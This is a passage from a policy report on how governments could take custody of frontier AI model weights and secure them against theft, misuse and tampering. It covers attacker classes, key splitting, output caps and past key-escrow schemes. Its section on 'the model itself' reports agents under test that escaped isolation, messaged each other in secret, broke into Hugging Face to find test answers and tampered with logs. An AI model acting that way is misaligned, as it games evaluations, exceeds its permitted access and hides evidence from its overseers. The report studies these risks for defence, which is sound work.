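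### Sharing control of the known copies

Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model's weights to the data centre that trained it, or to a small number of other sites, so that a monitoring country would know every place where the model could run. They rate this as moderately feasible within one to five years. The security would have to stop insiders from the host country from taking the weights, even on their government's orders, and another country would need to be able to check it continuously. Developers would also have to put the security in place early, because once a copy has escaped, the monitoring country would no longer know everywhere the model could run, even if the other copies stayed confined.

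The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), draft rules for the highest level on RAND's scale, gives some idea of what confinement would involve. Each weight enclave, the isolated part of a network where systems may access the weights directly, would have to be within a single facility. No network could directly connect enclaves at different sites, and large transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives with guards or other physical protection. These rules would make it hard to train one model across several data centres, a problem the standard leaves open.

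Other proposals would share ownership as well as oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at heavily secured facilities. Fewer organisations would hold such weights, and each ally could monitor the others. China would have no more reason to trust this arrangement than an American one, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the plan.

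A vault that both the United States and China trusted would be much harder to build. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar facility, a jointly trusted data centre for checking each other's computing. It might need a new building in a neutral country, and both sides would have to be confident that no supplier had put a hidden weakness in the chips. They think this could take years of collaboration. An earlier attempt at joint control of a dangerous technology, the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, failed.

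All these schemes assume that the known copies are the only ones. That assumption is most plausible when joint control begins before training, and least plausible when a company has already been running the model on rented machines for a year.

### Inspecting a state's own vault

If one government took custody of a dangerous model, its rivals would want to see where it kept the weights. The most secure place would often be a military or intelligence site, where governments are least willing to admit foreigners. Barnett expects some states to refuse to include military data centres in any tracking scheme. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities for this reason. A government that followed this advice could not store the weights in some of its best-guarded buildings.

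Officials would also worry about what inspectors could learn. An inspector who sees enough of a vault to judge its defences also learns something about how to get past them, and may work for the country most interested in stealing the weights.

Under the draft treaty, inspecting a suspected site would require consensus on the executive council, so either the United States or China could block a visit to its own vault. Even if the council agreed, the host would still approve the individual inspectors and have up to 24 hours to let them in. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but the draft does not mention network connections, through which the weights could leave the building well within 24 hours.

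Barnett points to the START treaties as a reason for hope, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also suggests less intrusive methods, such as satellite images, studies of power supplies, and purchase records. These could reveal a building full of chips but would be little help in finding a disconnected drive in a safe. Even a full inspection could at best confirm that the declared copy was still there and had not been used, because a second copy could be anywhere else in the country.

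### Locking models as they are trained

Model locking would make a hidden copy useless without requiring anyone to find it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that encrypt a model's weights during training. A secure processor would control all data entering and leaving each chip, and any weights that left it would be unreadable without a key. Researchers could still train and test the model on approved machines. To run it anywhere else, they would need the key from an oversight body, which could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. The design could also require several parties to agree before anyone decrypts the weights.

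*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that could do this. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a "guarantee processor", ideally one with a public design that every country could examine. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), calls the result a "logical wall" around a group of approved chips.

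Encryption that kept the weights unreadable outside the chips would largely solve the deletion problem, because destroying the keys would in effect delete every copy at once, including undeclared ones. If the United States and China each held part of a split key, either could do this by destroying its own part, provided that no complete key survived inside a chip. The rival would have to trust the hardware instead of the developer's list of copies.

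That hardware is not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding secure processors to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that developing new chips and getting enough of them into use would take two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats a warning that high standards of physical security "could take several years". The enclosure would also have to withstand attack by its owner, who could work on it in private for months and has many more chips to practise on.

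Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that locking would not stop a developer from misusing a model on its own approved machines. A government that controlled such machines could misuse the model too. A key held only by an American regulator would not reassure China, but requiring both countries to unlock the model would let either one block a use that the other considered essential.

The wall also has to enclose every large training run. Governments would need to require locking chips for high-risk training, because a developer that used older chips, or chips from a country outside the agreement, would end up with ordinary readable weights. *International Security Applications* therefore pairs the wall with separate checks that no large training runs are taking place outside it, which would still require searching for hidden clusters. Locking also comes too late for today's frontier models,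 which developers trained on chips without the feature. A government could encrypt its own copy of one of these models now, but any other copies would remain readable.

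## Who would try to steal weights from a government, and how

Most public work on who is likely to steal model weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examined how somebody might steal a model from an AI company. Its list of attackers applies to a government too, but a government also faces threats from within the state, which the study largely left aside.

### Five classes of attacker

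RAND classifies attacks by the effort behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up study on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reprints the definitions.

| Class | Comparable effort | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
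| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but existing access | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

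The classes describe operations, so a state might use a cheap attack on one target and a very expensive one on another. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 operations. Class 3 includes both insiders and criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop class 3 attackers. RAND is more cautious about the top level, saying that someone "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would stop most class 5 operations, so even a government that fully met that standard would have no guarantee of stopping them.

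### The 38 routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a company's weights. Fifteen are conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, or bypassing access controls. Five are specific to AI, including reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve intercepting signals or reaching networks that have no outside connection. Seven are physical, ranging from planting a device to a military takeover. Three go through suppliers, and five go through people, using methods such as bribery, extortion, or placing a recruit on the staff.

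RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems. Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for classes 1 to 3 but feasible for states. A company could therefore defend itself well against criminals and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

Strength against one kind of attack does little to make up for weakness against another. Better software will not stop a guard from taking a bribe, and a thief who finds a less secure copy can ignore the main store. Moving weights to a government changes which attacks matter most. Soldiers can defend a building against an armed break-in far better than a company's guards can. Nobody can reconstruct a model from its answers if the government never runs it, but attacks through people and suppliers are harder to avoid.

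### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. The experts rated how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where experts could debate one another. Most commented on only a minority of the routes. The final scores represent what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments that could not be averaged.

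Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation by the most capable attackers in a class is to succeed, using one route, against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attackers closer to the weights, even if they never get them. The scores therefore don't measure how likely a foreign intelligence service is to steal weights held by a government. They are more useful for comparing attackers and for spotting routes that a planned defence would leave open.

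The experts agreed most about amateurs and criminals and least about states, the attackers a government most needs to understand. Some thought Security Level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Many of the national security experts said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, any estimate based on published cases will be too low.

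Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 20 experts and found 44 routes to a company's technical know-how. Participants considered spies and careless or disloyal staff the most serious threat. This only partly supports the earlier study, because the researchers started from RAND's framework and because an employee can give away an idea in conversation, whereas stealing weights means moving a very large file.

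### The attacker at the top of the scale

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted in March 2026, is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion and access developed over decades. These figures closely follow RAND's class 5, so they are not an independent estimate of what states can do.

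The draft also explains why a state might make such an effort. A model that can automate AI research could lead to rapid further improvement, so a rival state might want to steal it or stop its owner from using it. The draft therefore covers sabotage as well as theft, whereas RAND studied only theft.

A state with enough chips and researchers might prefer to spend such a sum on training its own model. Theft makes more sense if the state lacks the chips, or if being months behind could be disastrous. An additional theft may also cost much less than that sum. RAND points out that states reuse their tools and infrastructure across many operations.

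Seizing a model could make it a higher priority for foreign intelligence services. The seizure would show that officials considered the model exceptionally dangerous, which would suggest that it was also exceptionally valuable. A quiet transfer would attract less attention but would be harder for a legislature or court to supervise.

### How well companies protect weights now

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that security varied between AI companies, that some developers had made no public security commitments, and that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to competition, because companies set their own standards and a firm that slows its research to improve security may fall behind one that does not.

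RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The task force behind the draft standard wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. RAND was especially pessimistic about defending a system connected to the internet with ordinary commercial products, so the judgement applies less strongly to an encrypted drive in a government safe.

An intelligence agency would still start ahead of most companies. RAND's SL5 requirements include protection equivalent to that for some of the most restricted Top Secret information, which intelligence agencies already have to provide. But SL5 has many other requirements, and many civilian departments have no facilities comparable to those of intelligence agencies. The Energy Department, which would receive weights under Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, runs nuclear weapons laboratories with long experience of secrecy, but the bill does not require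 it to keep the weights there.

Governments can also improve security without taking the weights. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to government programmes for vetting staff and testing defences, and to intelligence about likely attackers. They think mandatory standards would offer the best chance of protecting models against states, but at a high cost to industry. A fair comparison is therefore between government custody and custody by a company with government help.

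### Foreign intelligence services

A foreign intelligence service mainly threatens the first aim of custody, preventing theft, though it might also tamper with the weights. Government custody would help with some defences, because the state has counterintelligence officers, armed guards, and legal powers to investigate its own staff. The SL5 draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a class 5 attacker, and says companies may need government involvement.

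Custody also moves the weights into institutions that foreign intelligence services have been trying to penetrate for decades. Those services are more likely to already have access to an old ministry than to a young AI company. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Collecting models from several developers would increase the danger, because one successful theft could obtain all of them. Moving weights into government custody would help protect them from foreign intelligence services only if the agency secured them better than the developer had and no copy with weaker protection remained elsewhere.

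### Contractors and suppliers

A contractor with access could steal the weights, and a supplier could install equipment that lets someone else steal or alter them. An agency would probably buy the same kinds of chips and software as the developer, so it would have many of the same weaknesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts considered software supply-chain attacks feasible even for amateurs, but considered hardware tampering much harder for the less capable classes of attacker.

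The government may have more power than a company to inspect suppliers and reject risky ones, but it might also need more suppliers. Few officials know how to run a frontier model, so an agency would probably hire the developer's engineers, an outside technology firm, or both. Each additional organisation brings in people whom the original developer did not have to trust.

Some evidence suggests that sharing weights leads to leaks. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently, and in both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers in 2023, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked the French company's model in 2024. None of these recipients was a government agency with classified facilities, but a government custodian would still be an additional recipient.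 If the model has to run, the risk from extra contractors could easily outweigh the benefits of better inspection.

### Other agencies of the same state

A government's own agencies are more likely to want to use the model than to steal it. A military or intelligence service might want to use a model with exceptional hacking ability, even if another department had promised to lock it away. This threatens the custodian's third aim, preventing unauthorised use, and could also lead to an unapproved copy. A secret programme would have an obvious reason to keep its activity out of any record that outsiders could read.

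RAND mostly assumes that the thief is foreign, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically. An agency may not need to break in. RAND's list of attack routes includes access that the organisation itself approves, and a custodian might struggle to refuse another department that cites an urgent threat and has more influence with the president.

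Moving the weights into government custody makes this threat worse. A private developer can refuse a government request, hire lawyers, or complain in public. The custodian's staff work for the same government as the people making the request, and secrecy laws may prevent them from revealing it. Requiring two people to approve each use would help only if the second person could safely refuse.

### Political leaders

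A president or prime minister might order officials to use the model against opponents, remove its safeguards, or conceal what they had done with it. These orders would threaten the aims for use, tampering and records. The leader would have little reason to steal the weights, because subordinates would already have them. RAND's framework leaves out this danger because the leader would act through orders instead of attacks.

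Leaders can also change what counts as authorised. If a minister can approve any use by signing a form, the custodian can follow every procedure and still help the minister abuse the model. To prevent this, a court or legislature would need to set limits that the minister could not alter alone, and people outside the chain of command would need to check the record of how the model was used.

Government custody makes it easier for leaders to misuse a model, since company staff can no longer block it. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in February 2026 to drop its limits on military use, the company could refuse partly because it still controlled its model. Company executives can also misuse a model, and voters cannot remove them, but custody transfers the model to leaders who already control the police and the army.

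### The model itself

A model can threaten its custodian only if somebody runs it. That danger became much less speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents, instances of a model that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to work separately from one another.

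AI agents taking a test found ways to communicate and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. No human had told them to do this. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a secret message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

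According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI's summary of its findings does not mention theft of model weights.

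OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. Another warning came on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected service and testing resumed. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

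In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. A government custodian would take roughly the same steps with a surrendered model, but OpenAI took them only after the damage had occurred.

A government that seized a model to test its hacking ability would face the same difficulty. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tests. The government could use similar safeguards for ordinary work, but it would have to remove some of them to learn the most a thief could do with the model. It would then rely mainly on the test environment to contain the model.

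A network with no outside connection would probably have protected Hugging Face, but not necessarily OpenAI's internal systems. On a government network, the neighbouring computers might hold military or intelligence secrets. OpenAI's technical report concludes that security controls must be independent of one another, so that a single failure does not defeat them all. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that some researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

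The agents also threatened the records that investigators would need. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside inquiry that included six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents tried to tamper with logs as they sought to make the test's scoring system accept cheating. A misbehaving model can therefore threaten all four aims of custody. It might copy itself out, alter files, do unapproved work, or hide the evidence.

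It is uncertain whether a government would handle such a model better than its developer. An agency might test fewer models and have no product to launch, so it could more easily stop at the first warning. But OpenAI's staff had trained the model and still failed to recognise what it was doing. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The model would keep those tendencies in government custody, and the agency might not have the training records that could help explain them.

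The SL5 draft treats models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. Many defences against foreign states should also work against such models, but it currently has no measures designed specifically for them. The problem extends beyond OpenAI: Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

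Human attackers can use the same abilities. RAND defined its attacker classes partly by the number of skilled people an operation needs, but hundreds of AI agents can now do some of that work. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon. A ten-member criminal group might then carry out attacks that RAND thought only a state could, and a custodian that relied on the 2024 scores would underestimate the group.

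## How a secure store for weights would be built

Attackers can strike when protection is weakest, so a government has to protect the weights at every stage from handover to destruction. No public design exists for doing this with a surrendered model. The nearest guides are the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which a task force drafted for AI companies, and the American government's attempt in the 1990s to hold the keys to encrypted telephones. Storing the weights without using them takes mostly familiar equipment, but running the model safely would take some hardware that nobody has built yet.

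### Handing over the file

The developer would begin by listing every copy it knows of, including checkpoints, backups and the copies on machines that serve customers. The list would establish which copies the developer must delete or protect. Officials could not prove it complete, but if another copy turned up later, prosecutors could cite the list as a false statement. The list should also cover the code and settings needed to run the model, since officials might not be able to run it with the weights alone.

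Next, the two sides have to agree that the file is the right one. Officials could visit the developer's data centre, give the model a set of test questions, and check that it performs as well as the one customers use. If they do this before the file leaves, the government's store never needs chips that can run the model. During the visit, both sides would also compute the file's digital fingerprint and sign a record of it. Someone outside the custodian agency, such as a court, should keep a copy of that record, because an official who could replace both the file and the record could tamper with the weights undetected.

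Officials would then encrypt the weights on their own disconnected machine before anything left the building. Using the government's machine keeps the key away from the developer, which matters if the developer has to delete its copies. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and using encryption built into the storage hardware. A second fingerprint, computed from the encrypted file, would let the custodian check its drives every year without decrypting the weights.

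A terabyte fits on one drive, so couriers can carry the file and nobody has to send it over a network. They would follow a two-person rule and use sealed containers. Because drives fail, at least two copies should travel, by separate routes. The key should follow only after the custodian confirms that the encrypted file has arrived intact, so that nobody could read a drive lost on the way.

### A store that never runs the model

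Once the drives arrive, the custodian can lock them in a guarded room. RAND recommends isolating stored weights from outside access, which is easy when no machine in the room has a network connection. The SL5 draft takes its alarm rules from American standards for rooms that hold highly restricted intelligence. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff have locked the material in an approved safe, and within five if they have left it out. Every few years, staff would copy the encrypted file to new drives, check its fingerprint and shred the old drives, none of which requires the key.

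The custodian can divide the key so that no single person or agency has all of it. For example, five holders could each receive one part, and any three of them could open the file. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the key as the constant term in the equation of a curve. If the key were 7, a computer would pick two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and form the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five parts would be the points (1, 12), (2, 21), (3, 34), (4, 51) and (5, 72) on that curve.

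Only one curve of this form passes through any three of the points, so three holders can work out the curve and read off its value at x = 0, which is 7. For every possible key, a curve of this form passes through any two of the points, so two holders cannot tell which key is correct. Real systems use keys up to 78 digits long and arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, so two parts reveal nothing about the key.

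An American version might give one part each to the Energy Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal court, the developer, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The president can give orders to the Energy Department and NIST, but they would hold only two parts and would need a third from the court, the auditors or the developer. The Energy Department would keep the drives, so the other holders could not open the file without its knowledge. If the developer were under investigation, an allied government could take its place.

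A thief would need an encrypted drive and three parts of the key, held by organisations with different staff, buildings and procedures. The scheme is weakest when three holders have combined their parts, because the whole key is then on one machine. They should combine them only inside the vault, on a disconnected computer that erases the key afterwards. They can then encrypt the file under a new key and issue five new parts. The old parts can't decrypt the new drives, but they would still decrypt any copy of an old drive. The custodian therefore has to treat the loss of an encrypted drive as serious, even though the thief can't read it yet.

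Any three holders can also block access to the file by refusing to take part. This is useful if a president wants the model for an improper purpose, but harmful if investigators urgently need to know why it caused an accident. A law could let a judge compel a reluctant holder, but the more easily a judge can do that, the less protection the holders provide.

Two holders can lose their parts without harm if the other three promptly open the file and issue a new set. If three parts are lost, no one can ever open the file again. That is much the same as destroying the model if the government only wanted to lock it away, but it could be a disaster if the model was evidence in a criminal case and the developer no longer had a copy under a preservation order.

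If, for illustration, a thief has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting each part of the key, the 3-of-5 arrangement gives the thief about a 0.12 per cent chance of getting the three parts needed to open the file. If each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its part, the risk of losing the file is also about 0.12 per cent. With a key divided into two halves, both needed to open the file, the risk of theft is 0.25 per cent and the risk of loss is nearly 10 per cent. The benefit of the 3-of-5 arrangement would be smaller if the chances were not independent, for example because all five holders bought the same model of safe or several of them colluded.

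### The Clipper chip

The American government has tried dividing keys before. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators listen in with legal authorisation. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes the arrangements. Each chip had its own key. As a computer programmed the chip, it split the key into two parts, each of which looked like a random number on its own. NIST kept one part and a division of the Treasury kept the other, at first on floppy disks in safes.

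To unlock a suspect's calls, an investigator had to send both agencies the chip's identity number and certify the legal authority for the wiretap. Officers from each agency then brought their disks to a special decryption machine. The investigator had to erase the key by the end of the authorised surveillance and confirm this to both agencies.

Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government. Their article lists the safeguards but does not assess how well they would work. When they wrote it, the agencies had not yet released any operational key parts, so it offers little evidence of how split custody works in practice. The split between the agencies was also weaker than it looked, because both answered to the president. Officials later considered custodians outside the cabinet departments.

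The cryptographer Matt Blaze found that, with about 42 minutes of trial and error, a user could make a prototype of a related device accept a fake version of the data that investigators needed. This flaw would have helped users evade the police, but it did not help a thief obtain the divided keys. The government gave up on key escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry and some American allies.

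*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) made the main technical case against storing encryption keys for government access. Dishonest staff can abuse a central store of keys, and it attracts outside attackers because one theft can expose many people's secrets. The system that officials wanted might have had to serve more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies and about 100 million internet users, and to answer each request within two hours at any time of day, which would have left staff little time to spot a forged request. Splitting each key among several holders would reduce some of the danger, but it would at least double the cost of running the store, and the reassembled key would be a new weak point.

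The scheme would also have ended forward secrecy for encrypted calls, because a government that wants to unlock old calls has to keep their keys. A system with forward secrecy destroys each call's key when the call ends, so someone who steals a later key cannot decrypt earlier calls.

Most of these researchers returned to the subject after the FBI's director and the British prime minister called for access to encrypted messages. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) concluded that such access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because society had come to depend so heavily on encrypted systems. It also found no good answer to the question of jurisdiction, since China could demand the same access as the United States and Britain. It cited the theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management, whose weak security exposed sensitive information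 from many other agencies, as a warning about relying on one institution.

In 2024, hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into several US telephone companies and reached the systems that the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps for the police. Preneel's *The ongoing crypto wars* includes this campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, among its examples of the danger of building interception into a network.

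Several of these objections apply to a store of model weights. Staff could still abuse their access, the reassembled key would be a weak point, and a vault holding several developers' models would be a very concentrated target. Jurisdiction would also be a problem, because if the US government can make a developer surrender its weights, other governments may demand a copy as a condition of doing business in their countries. Each copy would need its own vault.

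The objections about speed and scale mostly do not apply to weights kept offline. The store would have one file and five holders, who could know one another by name, meet in person, and take a week over a request. Abelson and colleagues had treated stored data separately from telephone calls, and listed dividing a key among several people as one way to manage it. In 2015 they complained that the police's need for rapid access would make it impractical to keep keys offline or divide them, "as security engineers would normally do with extremely high-value credentials", but an offline weight store can take both precautions.

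Forward secrecy does not matter here either, because a stored file has no past conversations to protect. The store would not weaken anyone else's security, whereas Clipper would have built government access into each user's device. Clipper also let the police decrypt calls without telling the phone's owner, who had the strongest reason to object to a mistake. A weight store could notify all five holders, including the developer, whenever someone opened the file.

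Much of this advantage disappears if officials want the weights at short notice. A government that insisted on opening the vault within two hours, or that ran the model every day, would have to keep the key readily available, which would make its store more like the wiretap systems.

### A store that runs the model

To test a model, officials have to decrypt the weights and load them onto chips. The SL5 draft is the most detailed public guide to doing this under attack from a capable state. It requires a network with no outside connections, and all the equipment must be in rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

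The rooms also need shielding against the faint signals that chips give off as they work, and equipment that stops information from leaking through the power lines. The cabinets that hold machines processing the weights need another shield, which cuts signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding is also meant to block messages that an advanced model might learn to send out by varying its machine's emissions.

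Weight enclaves are the most restricted part of the network. They may run only programs that the operator has tested, approved and digitally signed. The signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since. The chips would check the signature and run only programs that pass. The draft also bans interactive programming inside an enclave, so researchers could not write and run code there as they went along.

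Government testers would find this slow but workable. They could query the model freely from elsewhere on the secure network, but any experiment on the weights themselves would have to wait for approval. Signing programs one at a time is not enough, because someone might combine approved operations to leak data. The draft suggests fixing the order in which operations run, or allowing only bundles of operations that engineers have checked as a whole.

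Today's chips do not meet all the draft's requirements. A chip should keep its memory private even if an attacker controls the computer around it. The draft notes that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection depends partly on a separate processor, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. A government can partly compensate by guarding the building, but this does not protect against an attacker who works inside.

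Material entering the network also needs checking, because text or code from outside could manipulate the model or sabotage the work. The draft proposes holding all incoming data in a separate area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing suspicious items. According to the draft, even the best available screening cannot stop sophisticated attackers. A government that only tests models would need much less outside data than a company that trains them, and could write many of its own tests. But the surrendered weights also come from outside, and no screening method can rule out a hidden behaviour in them.

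If the secure network covers more than one building, traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that if one has a flaw, the other still protects the data. Governments can use devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the one the draft sets for companies. They could also avoid the link by putting everyone in one building.

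### The output limit

The draft's last defence is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the enclave per second. Software can't raise the limit, so it works even if an attacker has taken over the machines inside. Answers to questions are small and the weights are very large, so a low limit lets testers work while making theft extremely slow. The time needed to steal one terabyte is 8 trillion bits divided by the limit in bits per second.

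| Output limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Plain text the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 20 million words per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 20,000 words per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | About 2,000 words per second |

Compression shortens these times. But the figures assume that the thief can use the whole connection, and a thief who hid the stolen data among genuine answers would have to send it more slowly or risk being noticed.

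The draft leaves each operator to set the cap based on the size of the model and the likely attackers. A government could base its choice on how long the model will be worth stealing. If the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones, a model would lose most of its value during a theft that took 2.5 years, but not during one that took 93 days.

A government store could cap outgoing data much more strictly than the developer could, because two thousand words a second is plenty for a roomful of testers but far too little for a company with millions of customers. Recordings of the model's internal activity would contain far more data than its text output, but testers could analyse them inside the enclave and send out only the results.

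The cap has to apply to all outgoing data. If five enclaves held the same model and each could send 100 kilobits per second, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a fifth of the file from each and finish in about six months. That is a good reason to keep a dangerous model in one enclave. The cap cannot stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the guards and the two-person rule have to prevent that. It also does little against a model that is trying to cause harm, because a program for breaking into another computer may be only a few kilobytes long. The ban on outside connections has to stop the model from sending one.

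### A tamper-proof module

A weight enclave still depends on many pieces of hardware and software, and a flaw in any of several could expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing most of them with a secure weight module, a single sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. It would have no operating system and would accept only a small set of commands, such as a request to answer a question. Fixed wiring would separate the memory holding the weights from the memory holding questions and answers, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected.

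Banks and governments already use sealed devices to protect encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need something close to a full AI processor inside the seal. It would also have to resist attacks by a state's laboratories, which existing standards for sealed devices were not designed for. Leading firms estimate that this much tamper resistance will take between 18 months and four years to develop, and *AI Security Priorities* puts the full module "several years away" from production.

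Even if the module kept the weights perfectly sealed, someone who could ask the model enough questions could use its answers to train a second model that behaves much like the first. The module could limit what each answer reveals, add random noise, or check for suspicious patterns of questions, but nobody has shown how to prevent this kind of copying in general. A government that lets a small number of vetted testers use the model is much less exposed to this risk than a company that sells access to the public.

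Another drawback for testing is that the design's weight memory would accept data only once, so officials could not train the model further inside it. To test the model without its safeguards, they would have to train an altered version in an ordinary weight enclave and then load it into a new module.

Someone would also have to control the keys that let a module accept and decrypt weights. The manufacturer usually controls these keys on today's secure chips. A government could instead require three of the five key holders to approve each loading, so that split custody covered the running model as well as the stored file.

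More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society helped set the agenda's priorities. The module ranked eighth in importance, but its cost-effectiveness score was among the lowest of the 20 leading projects, largely because it would take so much effort.

### What could be ready by 2028

The SL5 task force is a non-profit group, founded in March 2025, that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and government security specialists. Its goal for 2028 or 2029 is that companies can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings and new chip features.

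A government would face the same delays. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its testing programme. The department could use existing classified rooms, but it could not design a new chip or put up a specialised building in that time. Weights handed over before 2028 would therefore probably go to a store that falls short of SL5.

The draft lists many open questions, and a government is better placed than a company to answer some of them. These include whether private vetting can be relied on and whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its building. A government has its own vetting system and inspectors, though neither guarantees honest staff.

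Other problems would be just as hard for a government. The draft leaves open whether chips with the required protections will be available in time, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data, and whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. It also does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which would greatly affect the cost of a government store.

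### Destroying the government's copy

If the government no longer needs the model and nobody has ever run it in custody, destroying any three of the five key parts makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups in other buildings. This assumes that nobody has secretly kept a part or the whole key, so the staff would still shred the drives.

Destroying a model that has been in use takes more work. Testing may leave readable weights on other drives in the enclave, and further training creates new versions that could be more dangerous than the original. The custodian should add each copy and new version to the inventory when it appears. Representatives of the key holders could then check each entry off as they watch staff destroy the drives, and sign the completed inventory. Their signatures would cover only the copies the government had recorded.

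The record of the original fingerprint is worth keeping after the weights are gone, because if a file turns up years later, investigators can check whether it is an exact copy of the one the government held. A thief could defeat the check by changing a single weight, so a mismatch would not rule out a leak from the custodian.

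## Model weights already running on government computers

No government is known to have a store for model weights that meets the SL5 draft, but American agencies already run commercial frontier models on secure networks. These deployments show how a government takes delivery of a model and how much control the developer gives up. They are not evidence of whether locking a model away would make anyone safer, because the developers supplied the models for officials to use and kept their own copies.

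### The installation at Los Alamos

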